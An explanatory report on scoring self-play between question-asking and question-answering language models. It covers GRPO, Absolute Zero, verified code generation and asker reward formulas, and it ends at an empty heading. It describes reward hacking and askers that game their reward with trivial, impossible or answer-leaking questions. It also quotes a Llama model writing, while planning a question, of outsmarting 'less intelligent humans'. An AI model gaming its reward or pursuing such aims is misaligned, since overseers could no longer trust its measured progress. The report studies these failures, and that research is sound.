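# How to score self-play between language models that ask and answer questions, without human judges

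## What is a self-play language game, and why is its winner hard to name?

In self-play, a model trains with a copy of itself as its opponent or partner. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each one, and changes so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Programs learned backgammon, chess and Go this way long before anyone tried it on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In the version for language models, one copy of the model writes questions, another answers them, and both learn from the result. This is attractive because having people write questions and check answers is slow and expensive, while two copies of a model can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing.

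An exchange of questions and answers, unlike a board game, has no rules that determine who won, so someone has to design a score to use as the reward. Training will then push the model towards whatever that score favours. Researchers have computed scores from the output of programs, texts that only one player can see, the rules of word games, agreement among the model's own answers, and other models' judgments.

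### How Go supplies the reward

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, is the usual point of comparison. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a randomly initialized neural network and gave it no human games to study. The program played both sides. A game ended when both sides passed, when one side's prospects fell below a threshold for resigning, or when the game reached a maximum length. A fixed procedure then gave the winner +1 and the loser −1. The network learned to predict, from each position, the eventual winner and the moves that a search through possible continuations ranked highly. The improved network then played the next batch of games. After about three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

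Learning from game results evidently produced a stronger player than imitating experts. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate expert players. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network beat it within the first day of training.

*AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's account for general readers (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), describes the program as "its own teacher". The program generated its own training games, but the rules of Go determined who won, and training could not change those rules. Every finished game can be scored with almost no effort, and a single result scores both players because one side's win is the other's loss.

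Even in Go, someone had to choose the scoring procedure. The conventions that human players use do not give a well-defined score if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled, so the researchers used Tromp-Taylor scoring during training and kept Chinese rules for the matches. The two scoring systems were similar enough that the difference did no visible harm. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended self-play training to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), adding a reward of 0 for a draw. The program received no knowledge of any of these games beyond the rules. Applying the same training to conversation would require a substitute for those rules.

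### One question with a key and one without

Suppose one copy of a model asks another, "What is 17 times 23?" A short program can calculate the answer, 391, and score the reply 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. The score is right even if both copies are bad at arithmetic, just as a finished game of Go can be scored correctly even if both players are weak.

Suppose the question is "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" One reply might emphasize armies that had become loyal to their generals, another the ruin of small farmers, and a third institutions that suited a city but could not govern an empire. A historian could defend any of them, so there is no answer key to look up. Writing a model answer does not help much, because a good reply may share hardly a sentence with it, and a bad reply may repeat most of it but get the causes the wrong way round. Ranking the replies instead of marking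 them still requires a criterion, since one reply can be more accurate but less complete than another, or clearer but more superficial.

The two cases differ in whether some procedure outside the model's own opinion can separate good replies from bad ones. This depends on the question, not its subject. "In what year did Caesar cross the Rubicon?" belongs to Roman history and has an answer key. Difficulty doesn't decide it either, since a program may be able to check the answer to a very hard integral in a moment. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a self-play system for open-ended tasks, says rules can't check such tasks because they have many valid responses and no unique correct one.

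*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes evaluation as a central challenge for self-play in tasks where answers cannot be verified, such as creative writing and open-ended dialogue. The usual substitute for an answer key is a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score answers. According to the paper, because preference data is limited, these scores often encourage stylistic habits rather than good content. They are also open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

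### Schaul's definition and his three conditions

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind gives the most general account of these games in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He borrows the term "language game" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, but he defines it more narrowly. Schaul's language game consists of an interaction protocol (a set of rules, expressible in code, for how one or more players exchange text) and a scoring function that gives each player a number at the end. Debates, negotiations and role-play all fit this definition if they are scored.

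The two questions above show that the scoring function is the hard part of this definition. Both use the same protocol, in which one player sends a question, the other replies, and the game stops. A programmer could write that protocol in a few lines. Scoring the multiplication takes a few more lines, but nobody knows how to write a scoring function for the Roman Republic question. Schaul himself calls the link between language games and usable feedback almost tautological, so the definition places the reward problem in the scoring function but does not solve it.

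Schaul asks what a model could learn inside a closed system, one that receives nothing from the outside world once it has started. He gives three conditions for improvement in such a system:

- **Feedback.** The reward must carry enough information to learn from, and it must stay in line with the purpose of the training. Reinforcement learning can correct a player's behaviour in the light of the reward, but it cannot correct the reward.
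- **Coverage.** The players produce their own training material, so they have to keep producing it across everything that matters. A model that only ever asks itself multiplication questions can receive perfect marks for years and learn no history.
- **Scale.** The model needs enough capacity, and the training needs enough computing power. Schaul sets this condition aside as a matter of practice, on the expectation that computing will go on growing.

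Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability when all three conditions hold. The position paper reports no experiments, and its claim depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", which qualifies each condition and which Schaul does not quantify. The paper is more useful as a list of places to look when training goes wrong. Feedback and coverage can fail separately. Even if a reward never ranks a worse answer above a better one, the model may never find the better one.

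The condition on feedback rests on a distinction between an observer and a proxy. The observer is outside the system and holds the standard that people care about. Because the system is closed, the observer's verdict cannot be used in training, so the players learn from a proxy, a score computed inside the system that stands in for the observer's standard. Schaul gives the example of a mathematical system whose observer wants to know only whether it has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The model earns +1 for each new proof of a statement in a given collection, once a proof-checking program has verified it. The checker ensures that each point reflects a valid proof, but a model could collect many points on easy theorems and come no nearer to the hypothesis. Schaul hopes that the model would build up reusable intermediate results on the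 way, and he remarks that mathematics avoids most of the trouble with feedback because its proofs can be checked.

The gap is much wider with the Roman Republic. The observer might be a historian reading the replies, and the proxy might be the number of distinct causes a reply mentions. Early in training, a higher count may well go with better replies. Later, the model may produce long lists of causes with no argument connecting them, and the proxy will keep rising.

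Schaul thinks none of the usual ways of training language models avoids this problem. Predicting the next word of human text gives a well-grounded reward, but that reward matches later use poorly and cannot reach beyond the text. Human preferences match the observer's standard by definition, but collecting them requires input from outside the closed system. A reward model trained on those preferences closes the system again, though the players can exploit its score, which is also weak on unfamiliar material.

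Schaul proposes replacing a universal score with many narrow games, because a designer can write a reliable scoring function for a narrow game. To score "answer any question well", the designer would have to settle every dispute about quality in advance. A "meta-critic" decides which of the games the model should play. It needs less precision than a judge of single answers, because it can let the model play a game for a while and then assess whether the effect was good on balance.

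This is plausible for each individual game but less certain for the games taken together. Games that can be scored reliably are not a representative sample of what people want from a language model, and they may leave out questions like the one about Rome. Practice at the narrow games would then have to carry over to those questions, and only experiments can show whether it does. Choosing the games also requires a standard. Schaul concedes that when the model both invents and selects its games, this larger game lacks the well-defined feedback of the small ones, and he leaves open whether a substitute such as the speed of learning would suffice.

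### The asker, the answerer and the judge

Papers on self-play between language models use several names for the same few roles. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a number of systems in one notation. This report calls the role that writes the questions the asker; papers call it the challenger, proposer or questioner. It calls the role that replies the answerer, known elsewhere as the solver or reasoner. Both start as copies of one pretrained model. Some systems add a judge, a model that scores questions or answers.

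A round of training begins with a question from the asker. The answerer then makes several complete attempts at it, and these sampled answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Next, a program, a stored answer or a judge marks each attempt as correct or incorrect. The share marked correct is the question's pass rate:

pass rate = (number of sampled answers marked correct) / (number of sampled answers)

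If the answerer tries a question eight times and six attempts are marked correct, the pass rate is 6/8, or 0.75. The pass rate depends on both the question and the answerer, so it rises for the same question as the answerer improves.

The two roles need separate rewards. The answerer gets 1 for an attempt marked correct and 0 otherwise, but the asker has no answers to mark. If the asker won whenever the answerer lost, as in Go, its best move would be a question that nobody can answer or that makes no sense. Rewarding it when the answerer succeeds would lead it to ask trivially easy questions, such as the sum of one and one. The systems that Yu and colleagues compare calculate the asker's reward from the results of the answerer's attempts, usually from the pass rate. In Absolute Zero, for instance, which marks answers by running a Python program, the asker's reward rises as the pass rate falls,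 but is zero if the pass rate is zero.

The asker's reward therefore depends on the answerer's marks, so an error in the marks distorts the training of both. Suppose a judge accepts half of the replies about the Roman Republic only because they are longer than the rest. The answerer learns to write longer replies. The question's pass rate is 0.5, which suggests middling difficulty, so in a system that favours such questions the asker learns to write more like it. For the multiplication question, a pass rate of 0.5 would mean that the model actually gets the product wrong half the time.

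### How rewards change the model: GRPO

A training method turns rewards into changes in the model. Most of the systems discussed here use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A reward of 1 means little on a question that the model always gets right, so the method has to compare each reward with the expected reward for that question. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops this network and compares the rewards of several answers sampled for the same question.

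Suppose that the answerer makes four attempts at a question and that their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards, is also 0.5 (dividing by the size of the group, four). GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage:

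advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

This gives the four attempts advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the text of attempts with positive advantages more likely and the text of the others less likely. Because the only reward comes at the end, every word of an attempt receives the same advantage, so a wrong step in an attempt that happens to end correctly also becomes more likely.

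| Rewards of four attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | all zero |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | all zero |

If all four attempts at a question get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, whether they were all right or all wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, when attempts are marked only right or wrong, the update from one question is the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction of change from the correct attempts and the average from the incorrect ones. If k of G attempts are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. With eight attempts, it is 0.5 when half are correct, about 0.33 when only one is, and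 zero when all are correct or all are incorrect.

Groups without any disagreement are common. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts agree with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that probability is less than 1% for a question the model solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematical problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025), a training system that builds on GRPO, samples more questions than it needs and discards those with a pass rate of 0 or 1. In self-play, the questions do not come from a fixed list, so one can also train the asker to write questions on which the answerer's attempts differ.

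Yu and colleagues train the asker with GRPO as well, comparing a group of candidate questions instead of a group of answers. If the asker writes eight candidates and the answerer attempts each one eight times, a single comparison among questions requires generating and marking 64 answers.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the marks, whether or not the differences between them are meaningful. Suppose a judge grades four replies about the Roman Republic at 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.0 out of ten. The mean is 7.05, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1, as large as those for two right and two wrong answers to the multiplication. The tenth of a point may be only noise in the judge's grading, but after the division it has the same weight in training as the difference between a correct product and an incorrect one.

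## Can a program or a proof checker mark the answers?

A program can mark any question whose answer it can obtain by running code, such as 17 times 23. For self-play, the asker must also produce an endless supply of such questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this by having the asker write small Python programs, each with an input. Python runs the program and the output becomes the answer key, so the key is correct even if the asker misjudges what its program does. This kind of reward is called grounded, meaning that it comes from something outside the model's own judgment.

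### One small program through the loop

A single model both asks and answers the questions. Before it writes a question, it sees six earlier tasks from a growing store, with an instruction to write something different. Before training began, Zhao and colleagues filled the store by prompting the model for tasks, starting from one example of their own, a function that returns its input unchanged.

Suppose the asker writes the function below, which adds up the odd numbers in a list, and proposes the input [3, 4, 7]:

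```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1)
```

A filter rejects programs that use certain Python modules, including those for random numbers and dates. Python runs the function to check that it returns something without an error, then runs it again to check that the output is the same. If the output varied, a correct prediction could be marked wrong. A program that returns a different value one time in a hundred would still pass about 98% of the time. Here both runs return 10, so the program, the input and the output go into the store together.

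The answerer has to supply a missing part. In what the paper calls deduction, it sees the function and the input and predicts the output, so only 10 is correct. In abduction, it sees the function and the output, 10, and has to find an input. Several lists produce 10, so Python runs the function on the answerer's list and checks whether the output matches. The list [1, 9] earns the same reward as the original.

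In an induction task, the answerer must write the program itself. The asker takes a stored function, writes ten new inputs for it and adds a message, such as "add up the odd numbers". Python computes the ten outputs. The answerer sees the message and five of the input-output pairs, and its program must also reproduce the other five. A program that only lists the five visible pairs will fail.

The asker's reward depends on the pass rate over eight attempts, each marked 1 or 0. Zhao and colleagues train the answerer with penalties instead of the 0, giving −0.5 for a wrong reply in the required format and −1 for any reply that breaks the format. An answerer that adds up all three numbers and replies 14 gets −0.5, while one that works out the correct answer, 10, but omits the tags around it gets −1. Because the penalties differ, a model that cannot yet solve a task can still learn to reply in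 a form the checker can read. The asker also gets −1 for a program that fails the checks.

GRPO compares attempts at the same question. Absolute Zero instead computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each of the six combinations of role and task type, so it compares an attempt at predicting an output with attempts at all the other output questions in the batch. A correct answer to a question that the model always gets right will usually still have a positive advantage, whereas GRPO would give it zero.

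### What the models gained

Zhao and colleagues trained several models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one from Meta's Llama family. The "Coder" variants had already had extra training on program code. The labels 3B, 7B and 14B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in its network. The researchers tested the models on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which supplied training questions.

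| Starting model | Code average, before and after | Maths average, before and after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

The two 7B models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics after practising only on small programs. Models that other groups trained on human-selected programming problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

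Among the coder models, the overall gain grows with size, from 5.7 to 10.2 to 13.2 points, and Zhao and colleagues infer that larger models benefit more. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the 14B coder model started with a lower maths average than the 7B one and so had more room to improve. The gains also differ less between the general models, which lack the extra training on code. Calculated from the listed benchmark scores, they are about 8.0 points for 14B and 7.0 for 7B.

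The paper also claims the best overall average among comparable 7B models, including those trained on human-selected problems. The 7B coder model scored 50.4, and the next best, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, and self-play starting from the same model scored only 46.8. In mathematics alone, several models trained on mathematics problems beat both self-play models, and the best of them averaged 45.8. Self-play with Python therefore came close to matching training on human-selected problems, and exceeded it only on the combined average and, by 0.3 points, on code.

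Some of the component scores are also noisy. Two of the six maths benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, and each model answered each problem once. The 7B coder model's score on the 2024 edition rose from 6.7 to 20.0, which means it solved four more problems.

Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them, using the general 7B model. Training on output prediction alone raised the overall average from 39.8 to 43.3, about half of the full gain. Adding the search for inputs raised it to 43.8, and adding program writing as well raised it to 46.8, the full method's score. With all three task types but no training for the asker, the average was 45.4.

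At step 132 of its training, while planning a question, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report that such worrying passages appeared occasionally. The asker's instructions partly explain the wording, since they call for a puzzle that a "test subject" will find hard, as in an IQ test, but they do not mention less intelligent humans. The example shows that a correct answer key doesn't limit what the model writes while planning a question, though it doesn't show that the model acted on any such aim. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs human oversight.

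### What "zero data" leaves out

The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the questions and answers used in self-play. Alibaba and Meta had already trained the starting models on large amounts of human text and code, so the asker could write a working Python function from the start. People also chose the three task types and wrote the asker detailed instructions that suggest trees, graphs, recursion and dynamic programming as sources of difficulty.

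Pretraining also makes the gains harder to interpret. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of how marking errors affect reinforcement learning, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from what the model had already learned or from a side effect of the training procedure. Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

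Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that training amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which repeated the random-reward experiment, adds that the starting scores are probably too low because the test prompt's format doesn't suit an untuned model. If so, some of the measured gain comes from the model getting used to the format.

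Absolute Zero's Qwen models belong to the same family, although none is the maths variant. Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with random rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gain in mathematics came from using Python to mark the answers. Results on the 2025 AIME help somewhat, because the test took place after Qwen2.5 was released and the random-reward gains largely disappeared on it. The 14B coder model went from solving none of the 30 problems to solving six, which is hard to attribute to memory. The 7B coder model went from one to three, a gain too small to show much.

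*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses no human text. The asker and answerer both start as random networks. The asker writes programs in a tiny language in which every sequence of instructions runs, and each program prints a string of bytes. The answerer has to predict each byte from the ones before it, so running the program supplies both the text and the answer key. Cowsik and colleagues chose a reward that favours programs from which the answerer can still learn. They rejected a reward for strings that were hard to predict, because random bytes would score well and the answerer would learn nothing from them.

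The answerer became steadily better at predicting natural text, images, speech and music with more computing, although it had trained on none of them. Answerers trained on randomly drawn programs in the same language improved much more slowly, so the asker's choice of programs mattered. Cowsik and colleagues did use natural data to choose settings such as the learning rate. Their models have fewer than 25 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a 7B model, and nobody knows yet whether the result holds at larger sizes. Programs can teach a model of any size general patterns such as copying and repetition, but facts about a particular world, such as the year Caesar crossed the Rubicon, have to come from that world, as Cowsik and colleagues acknowledge.

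### From example tests to proofs

In Absolute Zero, the program-writing task has a weaker check than the other two. A predicted output or a proposed input is either right or wrong, but a program that reproduces all ten input-output pairs may still fail on an eleventh. Such checks, which run a program on a few chosen inputs, are called unit tests. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program meant to recognise prime numbers, where the only test is that it returns "true" for 3. A program that returns "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else would pass. In self-play, accepting such a program would distort the training of both roles.

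Wilf and colleagues replace the tests with formal verification. The asker writes a specification, a mathematical statement of which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the input must be a non-empty list, and the output must be in the list and at least as large as every element. The answerer writes the function in the programming language Rust, and a tool called Verus translates the program and the specification into logical conditions and tries to prove them. If the proof succeeds, the program meets the specification for every permitted input, assuming that Verus works correctly.

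The answerer also has to help with the proof. For a function that reads the list one element at a time, it must state that, at every step, the largest number so far is one of the numbers already read and is at least as large as all of them. Without such hints, Verus may reject a correct program. This cannot be fixed completely, because no general method can accept every correct program and reject every incorrect one. An acceptance from Verus is therefore much more informative than a rejection.

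Because of this asymmetry, Wilf and colleagues don't train the answerer with GRPO, which would give a rejected program a negative advantage even when the program was correct and only the proof had failed. Instead, they sample ten attempts at each specification, discard those that Verus rejects, keep at most one accepted program per specification and train the model to imitate the programs they kept. Each round of training starts again from the original model, with a larger collection of accepted programs. The asker isn't trained. It receives example specifications, labelled from "easy" to "impossible" based on the answerer's latest pass rates, and a request for a new one at a stated level. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications it wrote were valid, and Verus filtered out the rest before the answerer attempted them.

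Training started with a 3B Qwen2.5 coder model and 274 specifications derived from human-written problems. The model never trained on human-written solutions. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that Verus accepted on two other sets of problems, MBPP and HumanEval.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with worked examples, no training | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Training on the 274 specifications only | 11.0 | 11.0 |
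| Self-play with new specifications | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| The same self-play, but training on unverified programs | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Marking the answers made a large difference, as the second and last rows show. New questions more than doubled the MBPP score when Verus checked the answers, but when the model trained on every program it wrote, right or wrong, they added almost nothing on MBPP and lowered the HumanEval score.

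*Propose, Solve, Verify* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) reports an improvement of up to 9.6 times in its abstract. That figure comes from a different setting, where the model practises on the test specifications without seeing their solutions. Self-play reached 36.8% on MBPP there, against 3.8% for training without new questions. But the untrained method scored 6.5% on the same problems, so the 9.6 times is measured against a baseline that training had made worse. The gain of 2.3 times over the same baseline on unfamiliar problems is a better guide to what self-play adds.

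Wilf and colleagues also found that alternating between asking and answering matters, apart from the number of questions. When the model practised on the test specifications, spreading 1,000 new questions over five rounds instead of one raised the share of accepted attempts on the original 274 specifications from 21.0% to 42.3%. Raising the number of questions per round from 4,000 to 32,000 lifted the score on the unfamiliar MBPP problems from 21.8% to 32.0% but left HumanEval flat, at 14.4% and 14.3%. Since every accepted program was correct, the flat HumanEval score looks like a failure of Schaul's coverage condition, not of feedback.

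### A correct answer to a poor question

A proof shows that a program meets its specification. Suppose the asker leaves out the second requirement in the specification for the largest number, and requires only that no element be larger than the result. A function that ignores the list and always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, would then meet the specification, and Verus would be right to accept it. The filter on specifications wouldn't catch the omission, because it checks whether a specification is well formed, not whether it describes a useful function.

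Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem with Python. To make the questions harder over time, they told the asker to build new programs out of earlier ones, but it often wrote a program that called an earlier one and returned the result unchanged. Python ran these programs without errors and produced a correct key for each, but the questions were no harder than before. Other programs contained variables that gave away the answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed those variables, performance fell, possibly because the asker's reward then depended on a program that differed from the one it had written. They therefore kept the variables.

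Better filters may catch some of these cases, but they don't help with a question like the one about the Roman Republic, because nobody can write a specification for it. The same is true of much of what people ask language models for, including advice, summaries and most essays.

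## What should the asker be rewarded for?

The asker needs a reward that leads it to write questions from which the answerer can learn. Marking the answers well doesn't ensure this, because Python can compute a correct answer to a worthless question. Most designers compute the asker's reward from the pass rate, p, because it measures how hard the current answerer finds a question.

The simplest choice is to reward the asker whenever the answerer fails. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) adapts its method from robotics research that did this, with one program setting tasks for another. If the answerer attempts each question several times and a fraction p of the attempts succeed, the reward is 1 − p, which reaches its maximum of 1 when every attempt fails. A hard but solvable problem may earn that maximum, but so may a request for a number x such that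 x + 3 = 5 and x + 3 = 6, a problem that lacks a necessary figure, or a garbled string. Flawed questions like these are much easier to write than hard but solvable ones, so the asker is likely to produce them early, and training then makes them more frequent. The answerer learns nothing from them, because all its attempts get the same mark. *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) criticises another system because an asker that simply minimises the answerer's reward tends to produce unlearnable tasks.

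Rewarding the asker with p itself has the opposite effect, because trivial questions and questions that contain their own answers then get the highest reward.

### Rewards between the two extremes

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues) keeps 1 − p but changes it to 0 when p is 0, so that impossible questions earn nothing. Chen and colleagues give the asker 1 if some but not all of the answerer's attempts match the accepted answer, and 0 otherwise. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses an "uncertainty reward", 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, which rises in a straight line to 1 at p = 1/2 and then falls in a straight line back to 0. The variance of the marks, p(1 − p), also peaks at p = 1/2 but follows a curve.

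In another system, SPICE, the asker works from documents. According to Yu and colleagues, the asker earns 0 for an invalid question and exp(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02) for a valid one, where v is the variance. The table shows what all these rewards would be for questions with a reliable answer key.

| Asker's reward | Formula | p = 0 | p = 1/8 | p = 1/2 | p = 7/8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difficulty | 1 − p | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
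| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, but 0 at p = 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning | 1 if 0 < p < 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 2 × the smaller of p and 1 − p | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance | p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |
| SPICE | exp(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02) | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

(The R-Zero entry is the same formula in a different form.)

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to questions that the model almost never solves, although they write that tasks of "moderate difficulty" earn the most. A question solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved four times earns 0.5. Yu and colleagues also note that the reward peaks near a success rate of zero.

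The preference for hard questions is weaker in practice, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the model would succeed. Suppose that its true chance of success on a question is s. The asker's average reward is then

(1 − s) − (1 − s)^8

where the second term accounts for the occasions when all eight attempts fail and the reward drops to 0. A question with a 2% chance of success earns only 0.13 on average, since it usually looks impossible. The average is highest, at about 0.65, for a chance of about 26%. With eight attempts, then, Absolute Zero's reward favours questions that the model solves about one time in four. That is fairly close to moderate difficulty, but it depends on the number of attempts. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to about 6%.

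Chen and colleagues' rule doesn't distinguish between a question solved once in eight attempts and one solved seven times. It excludes only the useless extremes, which are questions solved in every attempt or in none.

Their rule also differs slightly from the table, because they have no answer key. In arithmetic and algebra, they accept the most common answer as correct, so at least one attempt always matches it. They therefore count a question as too hard when every attempt gives a different answer. With eight attempts, this happens at p = 1/8, so the reward there is 0 instead of 1. Huang and colleagues call p the answerer's "empirical accuracy", but they too calculate it as the share of ten attempts that give the most common answer. It can't fall below 1/10, and it measures agreement rather than correctness.

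### Why a pass rate of one half teaches most

The case for rewarding variance comes from how GRPO uses the marks. Bay and Yearick proved that the update from a question is proportional to the standard deviation of its marks, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. This is largest at p = 1/2, so, other things being equal, questions with a pass rate near one half change the answerer most.

Huang and colleagues support their reward with a related result. They measure how much the answerer still has to learn by its distance from an optimal answerer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This distance is at least

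p(1 − p) / (2β²)

where β is a setting that controls how much randomness training preserves in the answers. The bound is largest at p = 1/2.

The result gives only a minimum for how much there is to learn. High variance guarantees that there is something, but the answerer may also have a great deal to learn when variance is low. If it always gets a solvable problem wrong, for example, the variance and the minimum are both 0, even though it hasn't learned the solution. Training by trial and error can't teach it that solution until one of its attempts succeeds.

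The bound also doesn't imply Huang and colleagues' formula in particular. At a pass rate of 1/8, their reward has fallen to 25% of its maximum, the variance to 44% and the standard deviation to 66%. Only these relative values matter when GRPO trains the asker, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels any constant factor. The variance is therefore not a weaker incentive just because its maximum is 0.25 rather than 1.

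A variance reward gives the same score to pass rates of 1/8 and 7/8, whereas Absolute Zero gives the harder question seven times the reward. One argument for preferring the harder question is that the answerer improves during training, so a question it now solves one time in eight may soon reach the most useful range, while one it solves seven times in eight is about to leave that range. The argument for variance also applies only loosely to Absolute Zero, which doesn't compare attempts at the same question with each other as GRPO does.

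Only 1.4 of the 7.0 points that the general 7B model gained overall in Absolute Zero depended on training the asker. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other, because a single model learns both.

### When answers get grades instead of marks

An answer to an open-ended question may get a score, such as 6.5 out of ten, so there may be no pass rate to calculate. Eva, a system Ye and colleagues introduced in 2024, works with such scores. It starts with mostly human-written prompts. The answerer writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The gap between the highest and lowest scores determines how likely the prompt is to be chosen for rewriting. A language model then makes the chosen prompts more complicated or more specific, or writes variations on them. Ye and colleagues don't train the asker, so they use the gap only to choose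 prompts.

The gap estimates regret, the difference between the score of the best possible answer and the score of the answer actually given. Nobody knows the best possible answer, so the best response in the sample takes its place, and the worst response represents the answerer's performance. Using regret avoids the problem with rewarding failure, because on an impossible prompt even the best response is poor and the gap is small. The gap is also small on a very easy prompt, where every response is good. If the scores were only 0 and 1, the gap would be 1 whenever the responses disagreed and 0 otherwise, the same values as in the table's Self-Questioning row.

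Ye and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2-9B model to compare several ways of choosing prompts. In the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval benchmarks, a judge model compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for response length.

| How eva chose prompts to rewrite | Arena-Hard, % won | AlpacaEval, % won |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting (starting model) | 51.6 | 55.0 |
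| At random | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| Highest variance of scores | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| Largest gap between best and worst | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| Smallest gap | 52.3 | 53.8 |

The gap gave the best result of these on both benchmarks. Variance did better than random choice on AlpacaEval but worse on Arena-Hard, which doesn't fit the theory well. Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, so a difference of two or three points may be largely chance. The training method may also matter. Ye and colleagues trained the answerer to prefer the best response to the worst, which is the contrast the gap measures. They didn't use GRPO, which learns from every response in a group. Variance also depends on the other scores, so 2, 8, 8 and 8 have a smaller variance than 2, 2, 8 and 8, although the gap is the same.

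*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) again uses the standard deviation. It trains the answerer with GRPO on grades from a judge, choosing from a large pool of generated questions those whose answers' grades have the highest standard deviation. The paper cites a proof that the variance of a question's rewards sets a lower limit on the expected improvement from training on it. Choosing questions with widely spread grades also reduces the risk that GRPO will turn a difference of a tenth of a point into a strong training signal.

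The asker in J-Zero, however, gets no reward for the spread. Its main reward is for difficulty, measured as 1 minus the average grade on a scale from 0 to 1. If four answers to one question all get 0.1, and four answers to another get 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the asker earns 0.9 for the first question and 0.5 for the second. But the selection step would reject the first question because its grades have no spread. Selection keeps useless questions away from the answerer but doesn't discourage the asker from writing them. Chu and colleagues still report improvement over ten rounds of training.

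### Penalties for repetition and bad formatting

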